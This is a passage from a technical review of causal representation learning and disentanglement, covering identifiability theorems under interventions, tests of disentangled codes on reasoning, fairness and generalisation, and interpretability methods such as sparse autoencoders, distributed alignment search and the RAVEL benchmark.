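von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, another paper with Schölkopf among its authors, drop the equations altogether. Both the causal mechanisms and the mixing function can take any form, provided the mixing function is smooth with a smooth inverse. Their theorem for two factors needs a baseline, one perfect intervention on each factor, and a *genericity condition*. The condition rules out coincidences in which the old and new mechanisms are so finely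 tuned to each other that a wrong code also fits. For more factors, they require two different perfect interventions on each. They assume that the learner knows the number of factors and that influences along different causal paths never cancel exactly.

| | Factors | Mixing function | Interventions | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear equations | linear | one perfect per factor | factors up to order and scale; graph |
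| Ahuja and colleagues | any graph, values that fill a region of space | polynomial | one do-intervention per factor | each target up to order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear equations, Gaussian noise | smooth, one image per set of factor values | one perfect per factor | factors up to order and scale; graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | any equations | smooth with smooth inverse | one perfect per factor, genericity condition | factors up to order and element-wise transformation; graph |
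| von Kügelgen and colleagues, more factors | any equations | smooth with smooth inverse | two different perfect per factor | factors up to order and element-wise transformation; graph |

None of these theorems requires knowing which factor each intervention targets. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make weaker assumptions, so the factors they recover may have arbitrarily distorted scales. They prove, however, that this distortion does not affect conclusions about how strongly the factors influence one another, because those strengths are the same in all the remaining solutions.

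*Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) gives conditions for recovering the causal graph, but not the distributions of the factors, from at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable.

### Why soft interventions give weaker results

Suppose the camera stays fixed, but the factory starts to use tiles of more varied sizes, so that Z₂ := Z₁ + 2U₂. This is a soft intervention on apparent size that changes only its noise. The two components of the code (Z₁, Z₂ − Z₁) are independent both before and after the change, so the learner cannot detect that position affects apparent size. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if all interventions are of this kind, every causal graph is compatible with the data.

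A soft intervention that changes how strongly one factor influences another is more informative. If somebody turns the camera only part of the way, the rule might become Z₂ := 0.5Z₁ + U₂. The distribution of positions stays the same, so the learner can still tell which factor comes first, but cannot separate Z₂ from the mixture W = Z₂ + Z₁. This is because the rule for W changes from 2Z₁ + U₂ to 1.5Z₁ + U₂, which is also a soft intervention on a single variable. A perfect intervention would have ruled out W, because W would have stayed correlated with position.

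The same ambiguity affects the causal graph. If Z₁ causes Z₂ and Z₂ causes Z₃, replacing Z₃ with Z₃ + Z₁ adds a direct arrow from Z₁ to Z₃, and soft interventions may not be enough to tell whether that arrow is real. When soft interventions change more than the noise, both Squires and colleagues and Buchholz and colleagues can therefore recover only which factors cause which others, directly or indirectly.

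Ahuja and colleagues found a class of soft interventions that reveals more. In their example, two balls are in a box, and the position of one limits where the other can be. An intervention may weaken this influence just enough for the second ball to appear anywhere in the box, wherever the first one is. The positions can still be correlated, but the range of one no longer depends on the other. Requiring the code to have this property limits how many factors each dimension can mix. If the range of the targeted factor becomes independent of every other factor, the code recovers the targeted factor up to shift and scale.

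### Tests on simulated data

Buchholz and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method. A network learns to tell baseline images from disturbed ones, and its last layer has the form the theory gives for the difference between their log densities. They tested the method on artificial data with random nonlinear mixing and on rendered images of balls, where the factors are the balls' coordinates. The table shows the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and the number of errors in the learned graph. Since an ordinary VAE produces no graph, the last column gives the number of errors for a graph with no arrows.

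| Data | MCC, new method | MCC, VAE | Graph errors, new method | Graph errors, no arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 factors, 100 observed variables | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 factors, 100 observed variables | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Images of 2 balls | 0.87 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Images of 5 balls | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
| Images of 10 balls | 0.89 | 0.22 | 11.0 | 37.2 |

These interventions cut the target off from its causes and also shifted its average. In another test, with linear mixing and no shifts, the same neural network reached an MCC of only 0.05, although the theorem still guarantees that the data determine the factors. A version with a linear encoder reached 0.90. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the neural network's low score to training, which often gets stuck in poor solutions when there is no shift.

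Ahuja and colleagues also used images of balls, and varied the number of do-interventions on each coordinate. One per coordinate gave an MCC between 0.33 and 0.43, three gave 0.65 to 0.74, and five gave 0.77 to 0.88. Going from seven to nine did not improve the MCC further. On artificial data that followed their polynomial assumption, a single do-intervention per factor gave an MCC of at least 0.95. The difference agrees with their theory, since the program that draws the balls is not a polynomial.

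### An optical experiment and cancer cells

In simulations, researchers choose the equations, so the assumptions hold or nearly hold by design. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), by Gamella, Bing and Runge, describes a test on a controlled optical experiment. They built the system so that the core assumptions of causal representation learning should hold, and they know the true factors because these are the inputs to the apparatus.

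None of the tested methods, which came from several branches of the field, recovered the factors. Most also failed on a simpler synthetic version of the experiment, so the difficulty of real images cannot be the only reason. Some methods also depended on assumptions about the mixing function that the real data violated. These results are strong evidence against using current methods without checks, but they do not contradict the theorems, which do not cover data that violate their assumptions and do not guarantee that training succeeds.

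Biology seems a natural application, because laboratories can disturb genes one at a time. Squires and colleagues used gene activity measurements from 90,000 cells of a lung cancer cell line, in which experimenters had overexpressed 83 mutations of the cancer gene KRAS. Squires and colleagues treated each mutation as an intervention and the unmutated gene as the baseline.

They began with a partly artificial test. They estimated a model from data on ten mutations and 100 genes, generated new data from it, and recovered the model from the new data. They used between 1 million and 100 million generated samples, far more than the 90,000 real cells, because the effects in the estimated model were small.

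They then ran the method on all 83 mutations and the 83 most variable genes. Five mutations, at two positions in the KRAS protein already known for cancer-driving mutations, acted on latent factors with many effects in the learned graph. In separate data on 589 lung cancer patients, five of the latent factors were associated with survival at a lenient significance level of 0.1 after correction for multiple tests.

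Nobody knows the true factors in these cells, so neither result can show that the method recovered them. The theory's assumptions are also doubtful here. It requires every mutation to act on exactly one latent factor and cut it off completely from its causes, but all 83 mutations are variants of a single gene and are unlikely to each disrupt a different mechanism. It also requires hidden cell states to relate linearly to gene activity. Squires and colleagues call the output exploratory and say the method needs further development before it can match complex real data.

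### The demand for clean interventions

The KRAS study illustrates a general objection. The single-target theorems need at least one clean intervention for every factor, and few natural processes provide that. A change in the weather alters the light, the colours and the clothes in a street photograph at once. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that if natural variation in text always changes sentiment and topic together, the recovered quantities will not reflect either one separately.

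Von Kügelgen and colleagues defend the assumption with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. But the hypothesis is only that changes usually affect few mechanisms, whereas their theorems require changes that affect exactly one. The number of interventions is also hard to reduce, because the worst-case result of Squires and colleagues applies even when all the equations are linear, and so limits any method that covers a broader class of models.

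Some methods use interventions that change several factors at once. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) does this for do-interventions and linear mixing. A do-intervention holds its target factors fixed, so they have zero variance, and the learner looks for a code in which as few dimensions as possible vary in each data set. The paper treats linear mixing as one stage of a longer process, since other methods, such as the polynomial argument of Ahuja and colleagues, can first reduce some nonlinear problems to linear ones. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) also studies the linear case, with unknown sets of targets. These results allow an intervention to have several targets, but they require different interventions to affect suitably different sets of factors.

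Researchers can also look for data that are already clean enough. Squires and colleagues suggest screening small molecules and keeping those with a selective effect on the cell. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under polynomial mixing, the learner needs no interventions if each factor has a limited range that does not depend on the values of the others. Position and size may then be correlated, but the learner can reject their sum and difference as candidate factors, because the range of the difference depends on the sum. In their tests on data without interventions, the MCC was at least 0.91 for independent, uniformly distributed factors, but only 0.59 to 0.73 for factors that influenced one another. Causes often restrict the range of their effects, so this condition tends to fail in the cases for which researchers developed the interventional theory.

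A learner can also aim to recover only some of the factors, or groups of them. Ahuja and colleagues prove that a learner can recover each factor targeted by a do-intervention even if nobody intervenes on the others. When several factors always change together, like a fork and knife that people only move as a pair, it may be possible to recover them as a group. Li and colleagues describe this as a weaker but often more realistic goal than recovering each one.

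## Whether disentangled representations help with later tasks

Researchers hoped that disentangled codes would speed up learning and help models handle new situations, and some later hoped they would also make models fairer. In most tests, researchers train many encoders, score how well each separates the factors, and check whether the higher-scoring codes do better on another task. The results are correlations, and a code that separates the factors well may have other advantages that explain its performance.

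### Solving visual puzzles

The large study of unsupervised methods by Locatello and colleagues found no reliable link between disentanglement and the number of labels needed to read factors from a code. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues, 2019) did find a benefit on a harder task, modelled on an intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One, two or three factors, such as object colour, stay constant within each row, and the solver must choose which of six pictures continues the pattern.

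They trained 360 encoders without labels, half on a modified dSprites and half on Shapes3D, using six methods, six penalty strengths and five random seeds. For each encoder they then trained ten puzzle solvers, for a total of 3,600. A solver takes the codes of the eight given pictures and one candidate answer, compares them in pairs, and combines the comparisons into a score. It chooses the candidate with the highest score.

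Every training step used 32 new puzzles. The table shows the rank correlation between the solvers' accuracy and the FactorVAE disentanglement score and, for dSprites, between their accuracy and the encoder's reconstruction error.

| Training steps | Puzzles seen | FactorVAE score, dSprites | FactorVAE score, Shapes3D | Reconstruction error, dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.69 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
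| 5,000 | 160,000 | 0.63 | 0.72 | −0.42 |
| 20,000 | 640,000 | 0.53 | 0.37 | −0.42 |
| 50,000 | 1.6 million | 0.39 | −0.08 | −0.62 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 million | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.67 |

Disentanglement mattered most early in the solvers' training. Later, the amount of information in the code mattered more, presumably because a solver with enough examples can learn to use an entangled code. The effect of disentanglement on accuracy was modest. On dSprites, solvers using the more disentangled half of the encoders were at most about 7 percentage points more accurate than those using the other half. Guessing gives 17 per cent accuracy on this task, and solvers eventually averaged about 80 per cent.

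The two studies' results differ partly because of their tasks. Locatello and colleagues tested whether a predictor could read one factor from one image, whereas the puzzles require comparing several images without knowing which factor matters. Take two white squares of size 6, one at position 20 and one at position 40. A code of position and size represents them as (20, 6) and (40, 6), and the second numbers match. A code of sum and difference represents them as (26, 14) and (46, 34), and a solver has to learn to subtract before it can detect that the sizes match. This fits van Steenkiste and colleagues' finding that the scores testing whether a code ignores changes in other factors predicted success best, while the mutual information gap had a correlation with success of only 0.22 on dSprites after 1,000 steps.

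The studies also measured different things. Locatello and colleagues used the ratio of accuracy with few labels to accuracy with many, whereas van Steenkiste and colleagues compared accuracies directly after equal amounts of training. But their first measurement came after 32,000 puzzles, so their result provides little evidence about the original hope, which was to learn from a handful of labelled examples. It also does not completely isolate the effect of disentanglement. On dSprites, how accurately boosted trees could read single factors from a code predicted puzzle accuracy about as well as the FactorVAE score did early in training, and better later.

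### Fairness towards an unrecorded factor

A classifier can be unfair even when the sensitive factor is unrelated to the factor it is meant to predict. Suppose the sensitive factor is background brightness, and half of all squares are large on both dark and bright backgrounds. The classifier's only error is to classify 40 per cent of the large squares on bright backgrounds as small, so it classifies 50 per cent of squares as large on dark backgrounds and 30 per cent on bright ones. This violates *demographic parity*, which requires the predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the sensitive factor.

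Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, measured the violation as

unfairness = average over s of TV(P(ŷ), P(ŷ | s))

where ŷ is the prediction, s is the sensitive factor, and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If both backgrounds are equally common, the classifier calls 40 per cent of all squares large. Each background differs from that by 10 percentage points, so the unfairness is 0.1.

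A disentangled code could make predictions fairer because a classifier can use the dimension for size and ignore the one for brightness, even if nobody recorded the brightness. To test this, Locatello and colleagues reused the 12,600 encoders from their 2019 study and evaluated more than 90,000 classifiers, taking each pair of factors in turn as the target and the sensitive factor. Unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven data sets, even though the target and the sensitive factor were always independent.

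All six disentanglement scores except modularity were consistently correlated with lower unfairness, and the correlation was strongest for DCI disentanglement. More accurate classifiers were also fairer, which could explain the correlation. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared each code with the five others closest to it in accuracy. The correlations weakened but mostly remained. The main exception was SmallNORB, where four of the six scores no longer predicted fairness.

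They also found a simpler way to choose a fair classifier, which is to pick the most accurate one. Among classifiers trained on different codes for the same target, the most accurate was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2 per cent of the time. This rule requires labels for the target but no measure of disentanglement, and it doesn't guarantee a fair classifier.

The sensitive factors in these images were properties such as wall colour, which the designers had made independent of the target. In data about people, a sensitive attribute is often correlated with the target. In that case, even a perfectly separated code does not produce demographic parity, because the dimension that encodes the target is distributed differently in each group.

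### New combinations and new values

Suppose the training images show ellipses everywhere but squares only in the left half. A square on the right is then a new combination of a familiar shape and a familiar position, and handling it correctly requires *recombination*. If the training images show nothing in the right half, the position itself is new, and the task is *extrapolation*. A disentangled code gives some reason to expect recombination, since every number in the new image's code has occurred before, but much less reason to expect extrapolation.

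Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested both on dSprites and Shapes3D. They trained an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE with two penalty strengths and a FactorVAE with three, using three random seeds for each, and asked them to reconstruct images of kinds missing from the training data. The gaps had three sizes, here for dSprites:

- *Recombination to element* removes one small group of images. They divided the range of every factor into three parts, which gives 243 combinations, and left out one of them (ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner).
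- *Recombination to range* removes a whole range of combinations, such as all squares in the right half, whatever their size and rotation.
- Extrapolation removes everything in the right half.

The models handled the small group but failed on the other two tests, and models with more disentangled codes did no better. Success on the small group is weak evidence of recombination, because the training data contains very similar images. Disentanglement did affect the kind of error. When the correct output was a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that appeared there in the training data. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) likewise describes earlier positive results for disentangled VAEs as not robust.

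Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, looked at the encoder instead, by testing whether models could predict the factors from new images. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches on dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and a set of artificially varied faces, using about 30 per cent of each data set for training. In the recombination test on MPI3D, for example, every training image had at least one of the robot arm's two movements in the first six of its 40 positions, and every test image had both in the other 34. Another test, *interpolation*, left values in the middle of the range out of the training data.

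The table gives the R² of some of the models on the real photographs in MPI3D. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Model | Random test images | Recombination | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Ada-GVAE | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| PCL (learns from pairs of images) | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
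| Convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The first three models learned a code without factor labels, and a small network then learned to read the factors from it. The other models learned everything from labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disentanglement. Still, training for separate factors did not produce the expected advantage. Among the disentanglement models, codes with higher DCI scores predicted better, with an overall correlation of 0.63, although the correlation varied between data sets and tests.

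The difference between recombination and extrapolation is clearest on Shapes3D. Most models recombined its factors almost perfectly (R² was 0.996 for the β-VAE and 1.000 for the convolutional network), but these two models reached only 0.34 and 0.49 on extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suggest that recombination is easy on Shapes3D because the floor, the walls and the object are always in about the same place, so a model can read each colour from a fixed part of the image.

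A network can generalize to new combinations of factors without a disentangled representation. On a version of dSprites that avoids ambiguous rotations, DenseNet scored 0.98 on new combinations, and a network that also receives each pixel's coordinates scored 0.99. The β-VAE scored 0.04 and the Ada-GVAE 0.09.

Schott and colleagues also examined errors when only one factor was outside its training range. The models still predicted the other factors fairly well, but their predictions for the unfamiliar factor shifted towards its average. For example, if the average size is 3.5, a model might predict size 5 for a square of size 8.

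### Why a separated code can still fail

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two possible faults. The encoder may give a new combination of factors the wrong code, or the decoder may be unable to produce the right image from a correct code. The two 2021 studies provide evidence of both.

Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factors as input. This input is perfectly disentangled by construction, yet the decoder still could not draw the combinations missing from the training data. Its training error depends only on what it draws for the combinations in that data. Two decoders that draw the same images for those combinations but different ones for "square, right" therefore have the same training error, and disentangling the input does not favour either one.

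A restriction on the decoder can settle the matter. Suppose that an image is the sum of one part that depends only on the floor colour and another that depends only on the wall colour. Three known images then determine a fourth:

image(red floor, blue wall) = image(red floor, white wall) + image(green floor, blue wall) − image(green floor, white wall)

This works because the floor and the wall occupy different pixels. The same sum fails for shape and position. Adding a square on the left to an ellipse on the right, then subtracting an ellipse on the left, leaves an ellipse on the right and remnants on the left. Li and colleagues include decoders that combine separately generated parts in their list of constraints used in causal representation learning, but such a constraint helps only if it suits the images.

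The encoder can also fail on images outside the training distribution, because the identifiability theorems do not determine which codes it gives them. To check whether the reading network was responsible for their results, Schott and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on the true factors, some with reversed signs. It reached an R² above 0.99 in every test, including extrapolation, so the disentanglement models' failures probably came from their encoders.

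This check was easy for the reading network because it only had to copy numbers or change their signs. Most theorems guarantee much less, namely recovery up to an element-wise transformation. If a code stores the logarithm of the size, a predictor trained on sizes from 1 to 6 has to learn the inverse of the logarithm, and its training data does not determine how that curve continues beyond 6. The predictor can therefore fail to extrapolate even when one dimension encodes size perfectly.

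### Real images and pretrained networks

All of these experiments used images with few factors, and most used small networks and synthetic scenes. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, used a more realistic robotics data set, with a million simulated images and over 1,800 annotated photographs of the same set-up. Some of its factors are correlated. They report that disentanglement predicts performance well on tasks outside the training distribution. Schott and colleagues, who ran a similar test, describe the correlation between disentanglement and performance in both studies as slight. Even a strong correlation would only show that more disentangled codes do better than less disentangled ones, and all of them could still do worse than a network trained on labels.

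Transfer between synthetic data sets seems easier. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) reports that the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D could be identified from a code learned on coloured dSprites without further training, even using only one dimension of the code. But when a target data set added a factor that the source lacked, further training did not seem to confine that factor to one dimension.

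Schott and colleagues repeated their MPI3D tests on rendered images of the same scenes and got broadly similar results, so real photographs may not be the main difficulty. They suspect the scenes themselves are hard, because the arm moves in three dimensions and can hide parts of the object.

They also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks were not trained to give each factor its own dimension. On the real MPI3D images, pretraining raised the extrapolation R² from 0.22 to 0.54 for ResNet-50 and from 0.07 to 0.39 for DenseNet, but it had little effect on recombination in either network. For ResNet-50, pretraining lowered the extrapolation R² from 0.15 to 0.11 on the rendered MPI3D images and from 0.63 to 0.46 on Shapes3D. Broad training data can therefore help without separated factors, but it did not help reliably in these tests.

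Today's large image and language models learn from far more varied data, and their usual training objectives do not require one dimension per factor either. These models can still handle many new tasks, which suggests that broad generalisation does not require such dimensions. It is harder to say how much of this generalisation comes from recombining familiar factors, because with so much training data few people can tell which combinations are new to a model. A network may also represent a factor along a direction that is not a coordinate axis. The scores in these studies would largely fail to detect this, because they compare factors with single dimensions.

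## Finding one-concept directions inside trained networks

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, its *activations*, for every word or piece of a word (a *token*). Training shapes these numbers to predict the next token, not to separate concepts. Rather than learning a new representation, researchers who want to understand or control a trained model look for directions in its existing activations that each represent one concept, such as the country a city is in.

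Nobody has a list of the true factors inside a language model, so most of the scores described earlier do not apply directly. But a researcher can change any activation and rerun the rest of the network. The usual test is to change the activations along one direction and check whether only the model's answers about one concept change.

### More concepts than dimensions

Most neurons in trained networks are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activations, therefore usually does not give a one-concept direction. One explanation is *superposition*, which Nelson Elhage and others studied in small networks in 2022. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, since they cannot all be perpendicular. This works if few of the concepts occur together.

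Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so nobody could interpret it in isolation. Later layers can still detect a concept by projecting the activations onto its direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Concepts present | Activations | Readings for A, B, C |
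|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The readings are exact when one concept is present and too low when two are. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the errors are much smaller.

### Sparse autoencoders

Under superposition, a code with one number per concept has to be longer than the list of activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns such a code. It rewrites the activations x of one layer as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard version:

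h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂ = W_D h + b_D
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The code h has one number per feature, and each column of W_D is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of one feature. The last term is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the numbers in h.

Without the penalty, many codes would reconstruct the activations equally well. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three numbers in h does not change x̂. For example, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both give the activations (1, 0). Their numbers sum to 1 and 2.5, so the penalty selects the first code, which uses a single concept. Sparsity also removes the rotational freedom that makes methods with Gaussian latents fail, because rotating a code with one nonzero number usually produces a code with several.

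A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes the remaining features weaker than they should be, so some later versions drop it. A *TopK* SAE, for example, keeps the k largest numbers in h and sets the rest to zero.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

An SAE learns without labels, so someone has to interpret its features after training. Supervised methods start with a concept and search for its direction. Most of them rely on the *interchange intervention*, which runs a model on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input.

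Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, apply it to questions about cities and other entities. To test whether some part of the activations carries the country of a city, one can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and store the activations at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of". At the last token of "Paris", replace the part under test with Tokyo's values.
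3. Let the model finish the sentence. If it outputs "Japan" instead of "France", the part carries the country.
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French", the part does not carry the language.

The replacement values come from a real input, but the network may never produce the mixture of Paris and Tokyo by itself.

A network can store a concept along a direction that combines several neurons, rather than in a separate set of neurons. For example, with made-up numbers, two neurons could store a country coordinate along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a language coordinate along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6).

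| | Neurons | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (−5, 10) | 5 | 10 |
| Tokyo | (10, 5) | 10 | −5 |
| Paris with Tokyo's first neuron | (10, 10) | 14 | −2 |
| Paris with Tokyo's country coordinate | (−2, 14) | 10 | 10 |

Swapping one neuron changes both coordinates and sets neither to Tokyo's value. Swapping the country coordinate changes both neurons but leaves the language unchanged.

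*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns such directions. It looks for a rotation of the activations after which the first k coordinates carry the concept. If u₁, …, u_k are the corresponding directions, n the activations for Paris and n′ those for Tokyo, the swap produces

n + Σ_i (u_i · (n′ − n)) u_i

Training runs the model with this swap on many pairs of cities and adjusts the directions, but not the model's weights, to make the answer for the second city more probable.

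### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to compare such methods. It contains 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, each with four to six attributes. The attributes of a city are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. They tested the methods on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. They generally used only questions that the model answered correctly.

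The *cause* score is the share of swaps that give the target attribute its new value. The *isolation* score is the share of swaps that leave a non-target attribute unchanged, averaged over all non-target attributes. The overall score is the average of the two.

An intervention that changes nothing gets about 50 per cent on this average, because its cause score is about 0 and its isolation score is 100 per cent. A result below 50 per cent means the swaps altered the other attributes more often than they gave the target its correct new value.

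The table shows the overall scores as percentages, each for the best layer. One test used entities that were absent from training, and the other used new wordings of the questions.

| Method | Trained on | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap all activations | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
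| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | correct answers after a swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | correct answers after a swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask | correct answers for all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | correct answers for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe finds the subspace whose removal makes an attribute hardest for a linear classifier to predict. The mask selects individual neurons to swap. A classifier trained on labels identifies the principal components or SAE features that belong to each attribute.

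Multi-task DAS did best because its training penalises side effects. Ordinary DAS rewards only a change in the target attribute, so a subspace that carries both continent and time zone can score as well as one that carries continent alone. Swapping the continent subspace found by ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Multi-task DAS adds a loss for every other attribute that penalises changes from the original answer. It found good subspaces with only about 4 per cent as many dimensions as the activations.

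Its lead comes partly from training on the two quantities that make up the score. The new entities and wordings rule out simple memorisation, but the comparison with unsupervised methods is still unequal. The SAE had 16,384 features, learned from 100,000 sentences for each type of entity. It was also at a disadvantage because it did not reconstruct the activations exactly, so its swaps introduced errors that a rotation avoids.

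Even multi-task DAS could not separate every pair of attributes. It separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. In Llama2-7B, the country swap in the Paris example would therefore tend to change "French" as well. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model rather than in a particular search method. Huang and colleagues also found that separation improved with depth. For the country subspace, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

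The benchmark counts an edit as a success if the network then places Paris in Japan but still in Europe. But a country determines its continent, so a network that computed the continent from the country would lose points for a sensible internal structure. For such pairs, low isolation does not necessarily mean the network has mixed up two concepts.

### Later results on the benchmark

Several groups have since applied RAVEL to other models and better SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Their version of the benchmark uses a learned mask to select which of Paris's features to replace with Tokyo's values. The *Matryoshka* SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size and trains each to reconstruct the activations separately, had the best results. It did slightly worse than the other SAEs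 on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity, so an SAE that improves on those measures does not reliably separate concepts better.

The Matryoshka SAE also had the least *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" rather than "pig" and "mammal". *C2R* (2026) gives some evidence against the plausible explanation that absorption causes poor isolation. Its training method produced less absorption than ordinary SAE training, but the two methods scored about the same on RAVEL.

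*AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that adapts its number of active features to the complexity of the input. The paper reports an isolation score of 0.65, higher than the other SAEs in its comparison, and calls the separation exceptionally clean. If the score has the same meaning as in the original benchmark, about a third of the swaps still changed an attribute that should have stayed the same.

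Work on supervised search has mostly confirmed the earlier results. On Gemma-2-2B, *MIB* (2025) reports that swapping all the activations fails to separate country from continent and language, while DAS has some success in the middle layers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies multi-task DAS to the language attribute of cities in Llama-3.1-8B and identifies layer 14 as the best place to intervene. Huang and colleagues had always intervened at the last token of the entity, whereas *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to choose the token.

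### Different seeds, different features

DAS finds a direction for a concept that somebody has already named. SAEs are attractive because they might list all the concepts a model uses, including unexpected ones. That would require the list to be unique, or at least the same each time somebody trains an SAE on the same activations.

Being able to interpret the features does not settle this. Joshi and colleagues point out in their position paper on causality that a sparse set of interpretable features may not be the only such set, and that automatic explanations can score well even on random structure.

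Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs learn a unique set of features by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, they first matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between directions.

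Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared only 42 per cent of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses concepts that another would find.

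The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, which may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can end.

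More recent work suggests that the disagreement matters less than these percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, however, they came from low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear, and different SAEs divided the same subspace into different directions. This resembles the theorems showing that a block of factors can be recovered but the individual factors within it cannot.

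### Features that split and combine

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether any size gives a *canonical* set, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible features.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" inserts features from larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into smaller ones to test whether the smaller ones are complete. The SAEs had 768 to 98,304 features and were trained on the language model GPT-2 Small. Some inserted features only duplicated what the smaller SAE already had and made the reconstruction worse. Others improved it because they carried new information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 features had nothing similar.

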